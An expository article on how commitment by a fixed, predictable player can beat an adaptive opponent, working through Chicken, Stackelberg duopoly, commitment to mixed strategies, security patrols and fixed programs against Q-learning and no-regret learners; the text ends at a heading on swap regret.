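# How commitment lets a fixed, predictable policy beat an adaptive opponent

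## Fixed players, adaptive players and what it means to commit

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what somebody else decides. Its games include rock-paper-scissors, wage talks, house sales and standoffs between states, and its players can be people, firms, governments or computer programs. A player's *policy* is its rule for what to do in every situation that can come up. A fixed policy never changes, though it may include different responses to different moves. An *adaptive* player revises its behaviour in response to what the other player does.

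In many games, an adaptive player does better than a fixed one. In others, a player gains by visibly restricting its own choices, because a sensible opponent then adjusts to the restriction. The economist Thomas Schelling gave this idea its classic treatment. The tactics he examines in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) rest on the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

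### Why a fixed player usually loses

If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's gain always equals the other side's loss. A fixed player might throw rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and never change those odds. An opponent who has watched for a while will play paper every time. Paper beats rock in half the rounds, loses to scissors in a quarter and ties in the rest, so the opponent gains, and the fixed player loses, an average of 0.25 a round. Paper is the opponent's *best response*, the action with the highest average score given what the other player is doing.

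The player who favors rock can avoid being exploited by using a *mixed strategy*, which picks among actions at random with set probabilities. Against someone who throws each shape a third of the time, rock wins a third of its rounds and loses a third, and the same goes for paper and scissors. Every reply averages zero, so an opponent can't exploit the mixture. When both players use it, neither can gain by changing. Such a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, is a *Nash equilibrium*. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) notes that this is the only one in rock-paper-scissors.

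The one-third equilibrium mixture is safe, but it wins nothing even from a weak opponent. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of an opponent who, over 100 rounds, throws rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times. If those frequencies reflect a lasting habit, scissors earns 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 a round. An adaptive player can also keep its risk low while it learns the opponent's habits. The same paper describes an algorithm, Deviation-Based Best Response, that plays an approximate equilibrium for a set number of opening rounds while recording the opponent's throws.

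Real players do have habits of this kind. The people in the experiment behind *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014) chose rock slightly more often than the other two, perhaps only because it was the leftmost option in the decision window. An opponent would not gain much by exploiting that, but could gain far more from habits with no randomness in them. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) models several opponents who follow a biased but deterministic rule in repeated zero-sum games, each facing a player who knows neither the payoffs nor the score and sees only the opponent's moves. For each bias in the paper, that player can learn what the opponent will do next and which action beats it, well enough to win nearly every round.

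### Chicken

The reverse case needs a game that is not zero-sum. In *Chicken*, two drivers head straight at each other. Each can yield (swerve) or hold (drive on). Each wants the other to yield, and both do worst if neither does. The payoffs below are from *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2002), with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| | Column yields | Column holds |
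|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **Row holds** | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

The two payoffs add up to 6 in one cell and only 2 in another, so the drivers are partly rivals and partly share an interest in avoiding the crash. Schelling called such games "mixed-motive". Each driver's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does. If the other driver yields, holding gives 3.5 and yielding gives 3. If the other driver holds, yielding gives 1.5 and holding gives 1.

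Two equilibria follow at once: Row holds and Column yields, or the other way round. Both yielding is not an equilibrium, pleasant as it is, because either driver could switch to holding and gain 0.5. There is also a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. Let *p* be the probability that the other driver yields. Then:

- yielding pays 3*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) = 1.5 + 1.5*p*
- holding pays 3.5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2.5*p*

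The two are equal when *p* is one half. If each driver yields half the time, neither can gain by changing, and each of the four outcomes occurs in a quarter of plays. Both drivers then average 2.25, less than the 3 each would get if both yielded, and they collide one time in four.

The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which of the three equilibria the drivers will play. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) looks at a close relative of Chicken in which two rivals can each claim an asset or defer. A rival who claims alone gains, say, 99, but if both claim, they fight and each loses 1. This game also has two equilibria in which one rival claims and the other defers, and a mixed one. In the mixed equilibrium, each rival claims 99 per cent of the time and has an expected gain of zero, because the expected losses from fighting cancel out the expected gains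 from winning. Myerson argues that any shared expectation about who will claim can settle the matter, whether it comes from custom, an arbitrator or a coin toss. Once Column expects Row to claim, Column's best move is to defer.

A player can also try to create that expectation on its own. Suppose that Row rips out the steering wheel before the start and Column sees it happen. This removes the top row of the table. Column can now get 1.5 by yielding or 1 by holding, so it yields, and Row gets 3.5. Row has fewer options but is 1.25 better off than in the mixed equilibrium. Column correctly anticipates what Row will do and responds as well as it can, using the same skill that beat the rock-lover, so it has neither made a mistake nor been fooled.

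Game theorists call the player who commits first the *leader*, and the player who sees the commitment and best-responds to it the *follower*. The most a leader can get by committing is the *leader's value*, or Stackelberg value, which is 3.5 in this table. By the sums above, yielding is Column's better choice whenever Column thinks Row is more likely than not to hold, so Column does not need to be certain about the steering wheel.

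The outcome depends heavily on which action Row commits to. The cautious choice in Chicken is to yield, since a driver who yields never gets less than 1.5, while one who holds may end up with 1. But Littman and Stone observe that a player who notices an opponent yielding every time has a reason to start holding. A driver who always yields therefore ends up with 1.5, much like the rock-lover. And a player who visibly commits to rock in rock-paper-scissors will meet paper and lose every round. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) thought the most striking contrast between zero-sum and mixed-motive games was that a player in a zero-sum game has to keep its strategy from being found out, whereas a player in a mixed-motive game can benefit from behaving in a way that the other side takes for granted.

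### Three conditions

A *commitment* here means a restriction that a player places on its own future choices, that it cannot undo, and that the other player sees before choosing.

Schelling's example of a house sale illustrates all of them. The house is worth 20,000 dollars to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than 16,000 dollars, and he will forfeit 5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than 21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He shows the seller the bet. The seller can now either accept 16,000 or keep the house, and he accepts unless he is acting out of spite.

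The commitment works only if the buyer makes it first, because the seller could have bound himself to 19,000 in the same way. Schelling imagines a culture in which saying "cross my heart" is absolutely binding, so bargaining ends as soon as someone makes a firm offer. If these people bargain by post, a letter binds its writer when he signs it but reaches the other party only later. If two letters cross, buyer and seller have bound themselves to incompatible prices and there is no sale.

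The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. The seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell at 16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party would collect nothing. Schelling thought that most contractual commitments move the negotiation to someone else in this way, in the hope that this person will be harder to reach or less willing to concede.

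A player can commit itself without ripping out the steering wheel. Schelling treats a firm commitment as a penalty that a player "voluntarily, irreversibly, and visibly" attaches to every course except the one it has chosen. The penalty can be finite, but it must exceed what the player would gain by breaking the commitment. In the Chicken table, a driver who has vowed to hold and meets another who holds gets 1 by keeping the vow and 1.5 by breaking it. A penalty of 0.3 for swerving would lower the payoff from swerving but still leave it the better choice. Any penalty above 0.5 makes holding the better choice whatever the other driver does.

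A commitment helps only if the other player knows about it. A driver whose brakes have failed, but who has told no one, can't yield and gains nothing from this, because the other driver's expectations haven't changed. The other player must also believe the commitment. It is *credible* when the other player believes it because the committed player will or must carry it out. Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make such commitments. Most methods are ambiguous or uncertain, so who can commit, and how, depends largely on institutions and circumstances.

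### Binding an action and binding a response

A driver who rips out the steering wheel in a game of chicken commits to a fixed action. A player can also commit to a rule for responding, which leaves its action open until the other side has moved. Schelling distinguishes ordinary commitments, which fix a course of action, from threats, which fix a course of reaction.

Chicken shows the difference when Column chooses first and Row replies. Without a commitment, Row would do the opposite of what Column does. Column knows this, so it holds, and Row yields and gets 1.5. If Row instead commits beforehand to copying Column's move, Column gets 3 by yielding and 1 by holding, so it yields and both get 3.

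Row's rule combines a threat and a promise, each of which requires Row to do something it would rather not do when the time comes. The threat is to hold if Column holds, and the promise is to yield if Column yields. Carrying out either one lowers Row's payoff by 0.5. Row never has to carry out a threat that works, but it does have to keep a promise that works. If Row could make the threat without the promise, it would be back to holding in every case and getting 3.5. A threat is also worthless if the threatened party can release the threatener from it, whereas a promise, as Schelling defines it, is a commitment to the other party, who may want to insist on it.

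A player makes threats and promises to influence what the other side does. Myerson points out that once the other side has acted, there is no general reason to expect the player to want to carry them out. This credibility problem is the central difficulty in the theory of deterrence.

### Fixed, predictable, committed

A policy is *fixed* if it stays the same over time, and *predictable* if an opponent can foresee its actions. A player is *committed* if it has bound itself first, irreversibly and in view of the other side. People often confuse these three properties, but a player can have any one of them without the others.

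A rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses among the three throws at random, with equal probability, has a fixed policy, but each throw is unpredictable. The player could announce this policy without doing any worse. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* mentions an opponent who instead repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order. A tally of this opponent's throws matches the equilibrium mixture, a third of each, but anyone who spots the order can win every round.

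Adaptive players can be predictable too, if their opponent knows how they learn. Littman and Stone suggest that a player who knows a simple learning program's settings and exact updating rule might teach the program to cooperate, exploit it for several rounds, then go back to teaching. This would work because the program would keep revising its behaviour in ways the player could predict.

A driver who has never swerved but still has a steering wheel is fixed, and people who know him would call him predictable. As long as the other driver expects him to hold his course, his habit works as well as a missing wheel, and he collects 3.5. But he can still change his mind at the last moment, and an opponent who suspects that he will has a reason to hold out. Against a driver who visibly cannot turn, holding out only leads to a crash.

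People accept the arithmetic of Chicken but disagree about how far it carries over to richer games and real opponents. One view is that commitment wins, and its defenders can cite a theorem about leaders and followers, as well as experiments. Another is that the advantage disappears when the follower can't see the commitment clearly or doubts it. A third is that commitment backfires when both sides use it, as when two cars without steering wheels collide. A fourth is that an adaptive player can remove the reason to commit against it by refusing to follow. These views differ on in which games being predictable helps or hurts a player, and on whether an AI system could credibly bind itself and gain by doing so.

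## The case that the leader never does worse

The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg made perhaps the first formal argument for leading in 1934. He took Cournot's duopoly, a standard model of two firms that sell the same product, and let one firm fix its output before the other. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) summarises his conclusion that a firm gains by committing to a quantity if it can. Later theorists let the leader commit to random mixtures of actions, and then to computer programs, which can raise its gain further.

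### Two firms and one market

Suppose the price is 120 minus the total number of units the two firms make, and production costs nothing. If its rival makes *q* units, a firm earns the most by making (120 − *q*)/2. When the firms choose at the same time, each firm's output must be the best response to the other's, which happens only when both make 40 units. The price is then 40 and each firm earns 1,600.

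If one firm commits to *q* units before the other chooses, the follower's best response is to make (120 − *q*)/2. This brings the price to 60 − *q*/2, so the leader earns *q*(60 − *q*/2), which is largest when *q* is 60. The follower then makes 30 units, the price falls to 30, and the leader earns 1,800 while the follower earns 900. The follower could punish the leader by making 40 units instead. That would cut the leader's profit to 1,200, but also the follower's own to 800.

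The leader has an incentive to break this commitment, because its best output against a follower making 30 is 45, which would earn it 2,025. A follower who suspected the leader could still cut back would have no reason to stop at 30, and the firms would move back towards 40 each. For this reason, *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) defines the model so that the leader cannot backtrack.

### Committing to a mixture

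A leader can also commit to a mixed strategy. Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011) use a small game in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* to show what this adds. The leader picks the row, the follower picks the column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

U gives the row player a payoff exactly 1 higher than D whatever the column player does, so without commitment the row player chooses U. The column player can work this out and chooses L. (U, L) is the only equilibrium, and it gives the row player a payoff of 1.

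If the leader commits to D instead, the follower gets 0 from L and 1 from R, so it plays R and the leader gets 2. D is worse for the leader in both columns, but committing to it doubles the leader's payoff because the follower switches to the column the leader prefers.

The leader can do better still with a mixture, playing U with probability *p*. The follower then averages *p* from L and 1 − *p* from R, so it prefers R as long as *p* is below one half. While the follower plays R, the leader averages 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so it wants *p* to be as high as possible while the follower still prefers R. Playing U 49 per cent of the time gives the leader 2.49, and 49.9 per cent gives it 2.499.

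At exactly one half, the follower is indifferent between the columns, but the leader gets 2.5 if the follower plays R and only 0.5 if it plays L. Game theorists usually assume that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour. Without that assumption there would be no best commitment, because the leader could always gain a little more by moving closer to one half. The leader doesn't have to rely on the assumption. If it plays D slightly more than half the time, R becomes strictly better for the follower, and the leader can make its own loss as small as it likes.

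The follower has to know the odds but not the outcome of the draw. If the leader chose between U and D by tossing a fair coin in full view, the follower would answer U with L and D with R, and the leader would average 1.5, less than it gets by always playing D. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that the right conditions are common enough, since followers can often observe how a leader behaves in the long run without observing what it is doing today.

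### The theorem

Von Stengel and Zamir proved the general result in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), later published in a journal as *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010). In any two-player game with finitely many actions, apart from complications with ties, a player who leads with the best mixed strategy gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The same holds for any *correlated equilibrium*, a broader kind of equilibrium in which a mediator coordinates the players.

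The part about Nash equilibria has a short proof. The leader can always commit to the strategy it plays in its preferred equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best response to this. If the follower has other best responses, the leader can change its strategy slightly to steer the follower to the one the leader prefers. So the leader can secure its payoff from that equilibrium, and it can commit to a different strategy if that would give it a higher payoff.

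In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and tells each player only its own part, and neither player can gain by disobeying. In the Chicken table of the previous section, a mediator could choose with equal probability among three outcomes: both drivers yield, only Row holds, or only Column holds. A driver told to hold knows that the other will yield, so it does best by holding. A driver told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or hold, and, as before, yielding and holding then give the same expected payoff. Both drivers therefore obey, and each gets about 2.67 on average.

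Row can use this arrangement to build a commitment. In the two-thirds of cases where the mediator tells Column to yield, Row is yielding half the time and holding half the time, and it averages 3.25. In the remaining third, Column holds, Row yields, and Row gets 1.5. Row can therefore dismiss the mediator and commit to the even mixture, to which yielding is a best response. A tiny tilt towards holding settles the tie, and Row has gone from 2.67 to about 3.25. (Committing to hold outright gives it 3.5.)

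The same argument works in any two-player game. The leader's payoff in a correlated equilibrium is an average over the instructions that the follower might receive, so the leader gets at least that average for at least one instruction. The leader commits to the mixture of actions it would play when the follower receives that instruction.

Conitzer and Korzhyk reach the same conclusion by writing the problem as a list of inequalities. In a correlated equilibrium, one set of inequalities ensures that the follower has an incentive to play its recommended action, and a second set does the same for the leader. A committed leader doesn't need that incentive, so the second set can be dropped, and removing constraints can never lower the leader's best achievable payoff.

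### Where the theorem needs care

Tilting fails if two of the follower's replies always pay it the same, whatever the leader does. Suppose that one of these replies gives the leader 5 and the other 0. No commitment can make the follower prefer one to the other, so the leader's possible payoffs run from 0 to 5, as do its payoffs in the equilibria of the simultaneous game. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) states that, in such cases, the bottom of the leader's range under commitment is at least as high as its worst Nash payoff, and the top is at least as high as its best. The leader can therefore get less than in its best equilibrium if the follower chooses the reply that is worse for the leader. Such a tie requires an exact coincidence in the follower's payoffs, which has zero probability when payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous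 range.

A more ordinary difficulty is that the best mixture usually leaves the follower with tied best replies. If the follower had a single best reply to some mixture, the leader could gain by shifting a little weight onto whichever of its actions gives it a higher payoff against that reply, without changing the reply. It could keep doing this until the follower was about to switch. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved that in almost all games the best commitment is unique and is either a single action to which the follower has a single best reply, or a mixture to which the follower has another best reply that hurts the leader. They also showed that, when the leader's payoffs are drawn from a wide range, the best commitment is unlikely to be a mixture at which this harm is slight.

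In the game with U and D, the harm is the drop from 2.5 to 0.5. A leader who plays U 49 per cent of the time removes the tie, but a follower who picks L by mistake loses only 0.02, while the leader still loses 2. Playing U 40 per cent of the time lowers the leader's payoff to 2.4 and raises the follower's loss from the same mistake to 0.2. That looks worthwhile against any follower who calculates imperfectly or sees the odds only roughly, so the exact optimum is a poor guide to what a leader should do. The theorem still holds, since 2.4 is far above the equilibrium payoff of 1.

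The guarantee also depends on being able to mix. A leader restricted to single actions may end up worse off than in equilibrium, like the player who announces rock. And when a single action is the best commitment of all, the leader generally gets nothing that it couldn't have got in an equilibrium. The shifting argument explains why: if the leader had a better action against the follower's reply, it would move some weight onto it, so the action must already be a best response. Chicken is like this: commitment only ensures that the drivers play the equilibrium in which the leader holds. In the game with U and D, by contrast, the leader gets a payoff that no equilibrium offers. (The duopoly leader manages this with a single quantity, but it has a continuous range of outputs to choose from rather than a short list.)

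Von Stengel and Zamir showed that most of the conclusions fail with several followers. Once the leader has committed, the followers still have a game to play among themselves, and they may not play it in a way that suits the leader. Conitzer and Korzhyk give an example with a wildlife manager, a lion and a photographer. The manager must go to one of two open spots, A or B, and wants the lion to come out into the open, preferably where she is. The lion can go to either spot or hide, and cares only about avoiding people. The photographer wants to be where the lion is, but would rather stay at home than go out and miss it.

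If the manager commits to spot A, the lion might come out at B, but the photographer will go there if it does so more than half the time. If she mixes between the spots, the lion hides. An ordinary commitment therefore gets the lion into the open at most half the time. But suppose she tosses a coin to choose her spot, signals the lion to go to the other one, and tells the photographer nothing. The lion then comes out every time, and the photographer stays at home because the lion is equally likely to be at either spot. Private signals add nothing to a mixed commitment when there is one follower, but they can double what the leader gets when there are two.

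### Computing the best commitment

Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 that a leader facing one follower can find its best mixed commitment efficiently. For each of the follower's actions, the leader finds the mixture with the highest payoff among those to which that action is a best response. The payoff and the best-response conditions are linear in the leader's probabilities, so each search is a *linear program*, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. The leader then commits to the best of the mixtures it found.

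In the game with U and D there are two programs, one for each follower response. Let *p* be the probability that the leader plays U. L is a best response if *p* is at least 1/2. The leader then averages *p*, so it does best by always playing U, which gives it 1. R is a best response if *p* is at most 1/2. The leader then averages 2 + *p*, which reaches its maximum of 2.5 at *p* = 1/2. Because 2.5 is more than 1, the leader commits to playing U and D with equal probability.

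Conitzer and Korzhyk merged the separate programs into one, which was usually much faster than the originals on randomly generated games with 50 actions per player. Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018), in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, note that a leader can also compute its best commitment efficiently when it assumes the follower breaks ties against it. With several followers the problem is usually NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the games get bigger. All of these methods take the follower's payoffs as given, and a leader that has them wrong may choose a mixture that leads to a different reply from the one it expected.

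The best-known users of the method are security agencies. A guard force can't be everywhere, and an attacker can watch its routine for weeks before choosing a target. Suppose one patrol has to protect terminals A and B. If the attacker hits an unguarded terminal, he gains 2 at A or 1 at B, and the defender loses 5 at A or 1 at B. Neither side gains or loses from an attack on a guarded terminal. If the patrol always guards A, the attacker chooses B and the defender loses 1. If it guards A two-thirds of the time, the attacker averages 2/3 at either terminal. Guarding A 70 per cent of the time makes B the more attractive target, and the defender's average loss falls to 0.7.

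If the attacker couldn't observe the patrol, the defender would still guard A two-thirds of the time in equilibrium, but the attacker would target A one time in six and the defender would lose 0.83 on average. So the defender hardly changes its roster. It gains because the attacker can see the roster and avoids the terminal where an attack does the most damage. Bulinski and colleagues warn that, in practice, scheduling constraints can prevent the defender from making the small shift that would steer the attacker.

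Los Angeles International Airport has used such calculations to randomise its checkpoints and canine units, and the Federal Air Marshals have used them to assign officers to flights. Bulinski and colleagues add the examples of US Coast Guard patrols, fare inspection on public transport and patrols against poachers. These cases show that agencies can compute such schedules and are willing to work by them, but they are much weaker evidence that leading improves results in practice. Measuring that would require comparing losses under the new and old schedules. Attacks on airports are far too rare for such a comparison, so fare evasion and poaching, which are more common, would be better tests.

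### Committing to a whole algorithm

So far the leader has committed to one action or one mixture. In a repeated game it can commit to an algorithm, a fixed policy that chooses each move based on all previous moves. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns (2022), in *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games*, study how much the leader can gain from this when the follower sees the algorithm and responds with its own best algorithm.

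The main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player cooperates or defects. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, commitment doesn't help the leader, because the follower does better by defecting whatever the leader has committed to. The leader therefore does best by defecting too, and gets 1. Committing to defect in every one of 100 rounds gets the leader 100 in total.

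Suppose the leader instead commits to cooperating until the follower defects, and to defecting in every round after that. The follower's best reply is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, when the leader can no longer retaliate, so the leader gets 297.

The leader can do better with a less fair policy. Suppose it announces that it will defect for the first 50 rounds and cooperate for the last 50, but will defect permanently if the follower ever defects. A follower who cooperates until the last round gets nothing for 50 rounds, 3 a round for the next 49, and 5 for defecting in the last, or 152 in total. A follower who defects from the start gets 1 a round, or 100 in total. So the follower cooperates until the last round, and the leader gets 397.

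The follower can always secure 1 a round by defecting, so it will reject any arrangement that gives it less on average. Within that limit, the leader does best by exploiting the follower in two-thirds of the rounds and cooperating with it in the rest, which gives the leader 13/3, or about 4.33, a round. Collina and colleagues compute this kind of ceiling for any two-player game, again with a linear program, and construct an algorithm for the leader that gets closer to the ceiling as the number of rounds grows. The algorithm puts the rounds that are worst for the follower first and the best ones last, so that at every point the follower has more to lose by rebelling than it could gain.

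All of this depends on commitment. Two players who couldn't bind themselves would both defect in the last round, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The committed leader cooperates in the last round even though it knows the follower will defect.

The leader needs to know more to use this power. Collina and colleagues give a pricing game in which a leader that has to learn as it goes can't count on much more than half of what an informed leader would get from even a one-round commitment. The follower also needs to understand what it is facing, and they show that finding the best reply to even a short, fast algorithm can be NP-hard. Their own construction avoids this problem because the follower can quickly check that playing along is best.

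### When the follower gains more

The theorem compares the leader's payoff with what the same player would get without leading, not with the follower's payoff. The follower's profit drops from 1,600 to 900 in the duopoly, and its payoff drops from 1 to about 0.5 in the game with U and D, but followers can also gain. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) studies two players who divide their budgets among several battlefields, each winning a share of every battlefield in proportion to what it spends there. Leading makes no difference at one particular ratio of the leader's budget to the follower's. Above that ratio, both players sometimes do better than in the simultaneous game.

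When firms compete on price, the follower can earn more than the leader. Suppose that two firms make similar products at no cost, and that each sells 40 units, minus its own price, plus its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 40, sell 40 units and earn 1,600, as in the duopoly. If one firm commits to a price of *p* first, the follower's best response is 20 + *p*/2. The leader then sells 60 − *p*/2 units and earns *p*(60 − *p*/2), the same formula as for the duopoly leader. So it charges 60 and earns 1,800, while the follower charges 50, sells 50 units and earns 2,500.

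The follower's reaction explains the difference. When a firm commits to a large output, its rival cuts back and the leader gains market share. When a firm commits to a high price, its rival raises its price too, which helps the leader, but the rival stays slightly cheaper and gains customers. Economists call this a second-mover advantage. Each firm does best by following, next best by leading, and worst when both choose at once. A firm that could choose when to move would therefore wait for the other to commit, and if both wait until they have to set prices at the same time, each earns 1,600.

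## Unyielding programs against programs that learn

If a leader and a follower play the same game many times, the leader doesn't have to announce its commitment, because the follower can learn it from experience. A learning program keeps comparing the payoffs of its actions. If the opponent never changes its strategy, the program arrives at the same best response as a follower who saw the commitment. This takes longer, and in Chicken the collisions along the way hurt both players.

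### Bully and Q-learning

Littman and Stone tested this with *Q-learning*, a standard method for learning from rewards. In its simplest form, a Q-learning program keeps one number for each action, an estimate of the total payoff from taking that action now and playing well afterwards. After each round, the program updates the estimate for the action it just played. With Littman and Stone's settings, the new estimate is 0.9 × the old estimate + 0.1 × (the payoff just received + 0.9 × the program's highest current estimate). The 0.9 inside the parentheses makes later payoffs count for less. Nine times in ten, the program plays the action with the highest estimate. Otherwise it picks at random, so it keeps learning the payoffs of its other actions.

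Its opponent, *Bully*, is much simpler. For each of its own actions, Bully calculates the payoff it would get if the other player made its best response. It picks the action with the highest payoff and plays it in every round. In Chicken, that action is to hold.

Against Bully, the learner gets 1.5 in each round it yields and 1 in each round it holds. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, yielding forever is worth 1.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 15, while holding once and then yielding forever is worth 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5. The learner's estimates move towards these two values and it settles on yielding, although its program does not represent another player.

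Littman and Stone also tested a program called Godfather and a learner that remembers its own last action and keeps separate estimates for each possible last action. Godfather starts by playing its half of a deal that suits both sides. If the opponent doesn't play the other half, Godfather next plays the move that limits the opponent's payoff the most. In Chicken, this means yielding first and then copying the opponent's previous move. Each pair played 100 matches of 30,000 rounds, and the table shows the average payoff of the program on the left over the last 5,000 rounds.

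| Chicken | Against a learner with no memory | Against a learner that remembers its last action |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner with no memory** | 2.452 | 2.391 |
| **Learner that remembers** | 2.535 | 2.868 |
| **Godfather** | 2.849 | 2.948 |
| **Bully** | 3.375 | 3.374 |

Bully averages less than 3.5 only because the learner experiments. The learner acts at random in a tenth of the rounds and holds in half of those, so Bully averages 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375. The learner averages about 1.48.

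Most pairs of learners settled into one of the two equilibria in which one side holds and the other yields. Chance determined which side won, so learners averaged about 2.5, with wide variation between runs. Two learners with memory did better because they yielded to each other most of the time. Every few dozen rounds, one would try holding, gain for a while, and go back to yielding once the other adapted.

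The same programs also played three other games, each with two actions, cooperate and defect. In all three, the payoffs were 3 each for joint cooperation and 1 each for joint defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bully's rule is to defect, so the learners defected too and Bully earned only about 1.2. Godfather earned 2.947 against the learner with memory, which could connect its own last move with Godfather's reply. In Deadlock, where cooperating is better whatever the other side does, all the programs cooperated.

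In the fourth game, Assurance, an unyielding program helps its opponent. Each player wants to match the other, but a player who cooperates alone gets 0 and one who defects alone gets 2, so defecting is the safer choice. Pairs of learners often got stuck in joint defection and averaged between 1.4 and 1.9. Bully cooperated until the learner did too, and earned 2.85. By the same arithmetic as before, the learner earned about 2.95.

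Bully does badly against a copy of itself. In Chicken, two Bullies would hold in every round and get 1 each, while two Godfathers would yield and get 3 each. Littman and Stone inferred this without running the matches. Their experiments cover four tiny games, two elementary learners and one choice of settings. But Bully's result doesn't depend much on those details, since any learner that finds its best response and experiments equally often would leave Bully with the same 3.375. It remained an open question whether more capable learning algorithms would also yield.

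### Learners with a guarantee

Much of the theory of learning in games deals with algorithms that have low *regret*. Suppose a game lasts *T* rounds. Let *r*(*a*, *t*) be what action *a* would have paid the learner in round *t*, given the other player's move, and let *aₜ* be the action the learner actually played. Then, with both sums running over all the rounds,

Regret = max over *a* of Σ *r*(*a*, *t*) − Σ *r*(*aₜ*, *t*).

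A *no-regret learner* is an algorithm whose expected regret grows more slowly than *T*, however the other player behaves. In a long game, it does about as well per round as the best single action it could have played throughout.

The no-regret standard takes the other player's moves as given, even though a different action might have changed them, so a learner can have no regret and still do poorly. For example, a learner that always yields to Bully has zero regret and earns 1.5 a round.

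Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a leader can earn at least the leader's value *V* per round, up to a small error, against any no-regret learner by playing the same action or mixture in every round. For any margin ε > 0, the leader can secure (*V* − ε)*T* over *T* rounds, minus a term that grows more slowly than *T*. The leader needs to know the learner's payoffs, but not which algorithm the learner uses.

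To see how the proof works in Chicken, suppose Row holds in every round. Column would have earned 1.5*T* by always yielding, and it earns 0.5 less each time it holds, so if it holds in *k* rounds, its regret is 0.5*k*. Since regret grows more slowly than *T*, so must *k*, and Row earns 3.5*T* − 2.5*k*. Good algorithms can keep regret to roughly the square root of *T*. With a regret of at most 100 over 10,000 rounds, Column can hold at most 200 times, and Row averages at least 3.45 per round. With a regret of at most 1,000 over a million rounds, Row averages at least 3.495.

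When the leader's best commitment is a mixture that it has to tilt to break a tie, a smaller tilt needs more rounds to be worthwhile against a learner. In the game with U and D from the previous section, the leader's value is 2.5. If the leader plays U 49 per cent of the time, the learner loses only 0.02 whenever it picks the wrong column, so it can make 5,000 mistakes with a regret of 100. Each mistake lowers the leader's payoff by 2. Over 10,000 rounds, the leader is therefore guaranteed only 1.49 a round, compared with 2.3 if it plays U 40 per cent of the time. Over 100 million rounds, with a regret of at most 10,000, the smaller tilt guarantees 2.48 a round, while the larger one guarantees just under 2.4.

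Deng and colleagues assume that the learner has no weakly dominated action, one that some alternative always matches or beats. Without this assumption, the leader might need the learner to choose an action that no adjustment to the leader's strategy could make strictly best for the learner.

### Getting more than the leader's value

A leader can sometimes do better still by changing its play on a preset schedule. This works against *mean-based* learners, which favour whichever action has the highest total payoff so far. If one action's total payoff trails another's by more than γ*T*, a mean-based algorithm plays the worse action with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. Several of the most common no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which adjusts the weight on each action according to its past payoffs.

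Deng and colleagues illustrate this with the game below. The leader picks the row, and its payoff is listed first in each cell. The top left cell contains a small positive number that depends on γ in their version and is set to 0.02 here.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Bottom against Right pays the leader 2, but a follower who sees the leader playing Bottom more than half the time will choose Mid, and the leader gets −2. If the leader plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 in every column, so its value is 0.

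Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the leader plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. To keep the sums simple, let the learner always play the action with the highest total so far. During the first half, it settles on Left. By round 500, Left has a total of 10, Right has 0 and Mid has −500. When the leader switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 a round and drops to zero within 10 rounds, so the learner moves to Right. Mid is now the best response and its total rises by 1 a round, but it starts so far behind that it catches up only at the end. The leader collects 2 a round for about 490 rounds, which averages 0.98 a round over the game.

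The leader's timetable is a fixed policy too. It would work just as well if the leader never observed the learner, because the leader can predict a mean-based learner's next move from its past.

The learner finishes with a total of about 0 and has almost no regret, since none of its three actions would have earned more than about 0 if played throughout. A follower facing the leader's best commitment would also get 0. But the learner misses the roughly 490 points it could have earned by playing Mid in the second half. Learners can lose more in other games. In earlier work on auctions, Braverman, Mao, Schneider and Weinberg showed that a seller can extract almost the entire welfare from a mean-based buyer, leaving the buyer with almost nothing.

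### Swap regret

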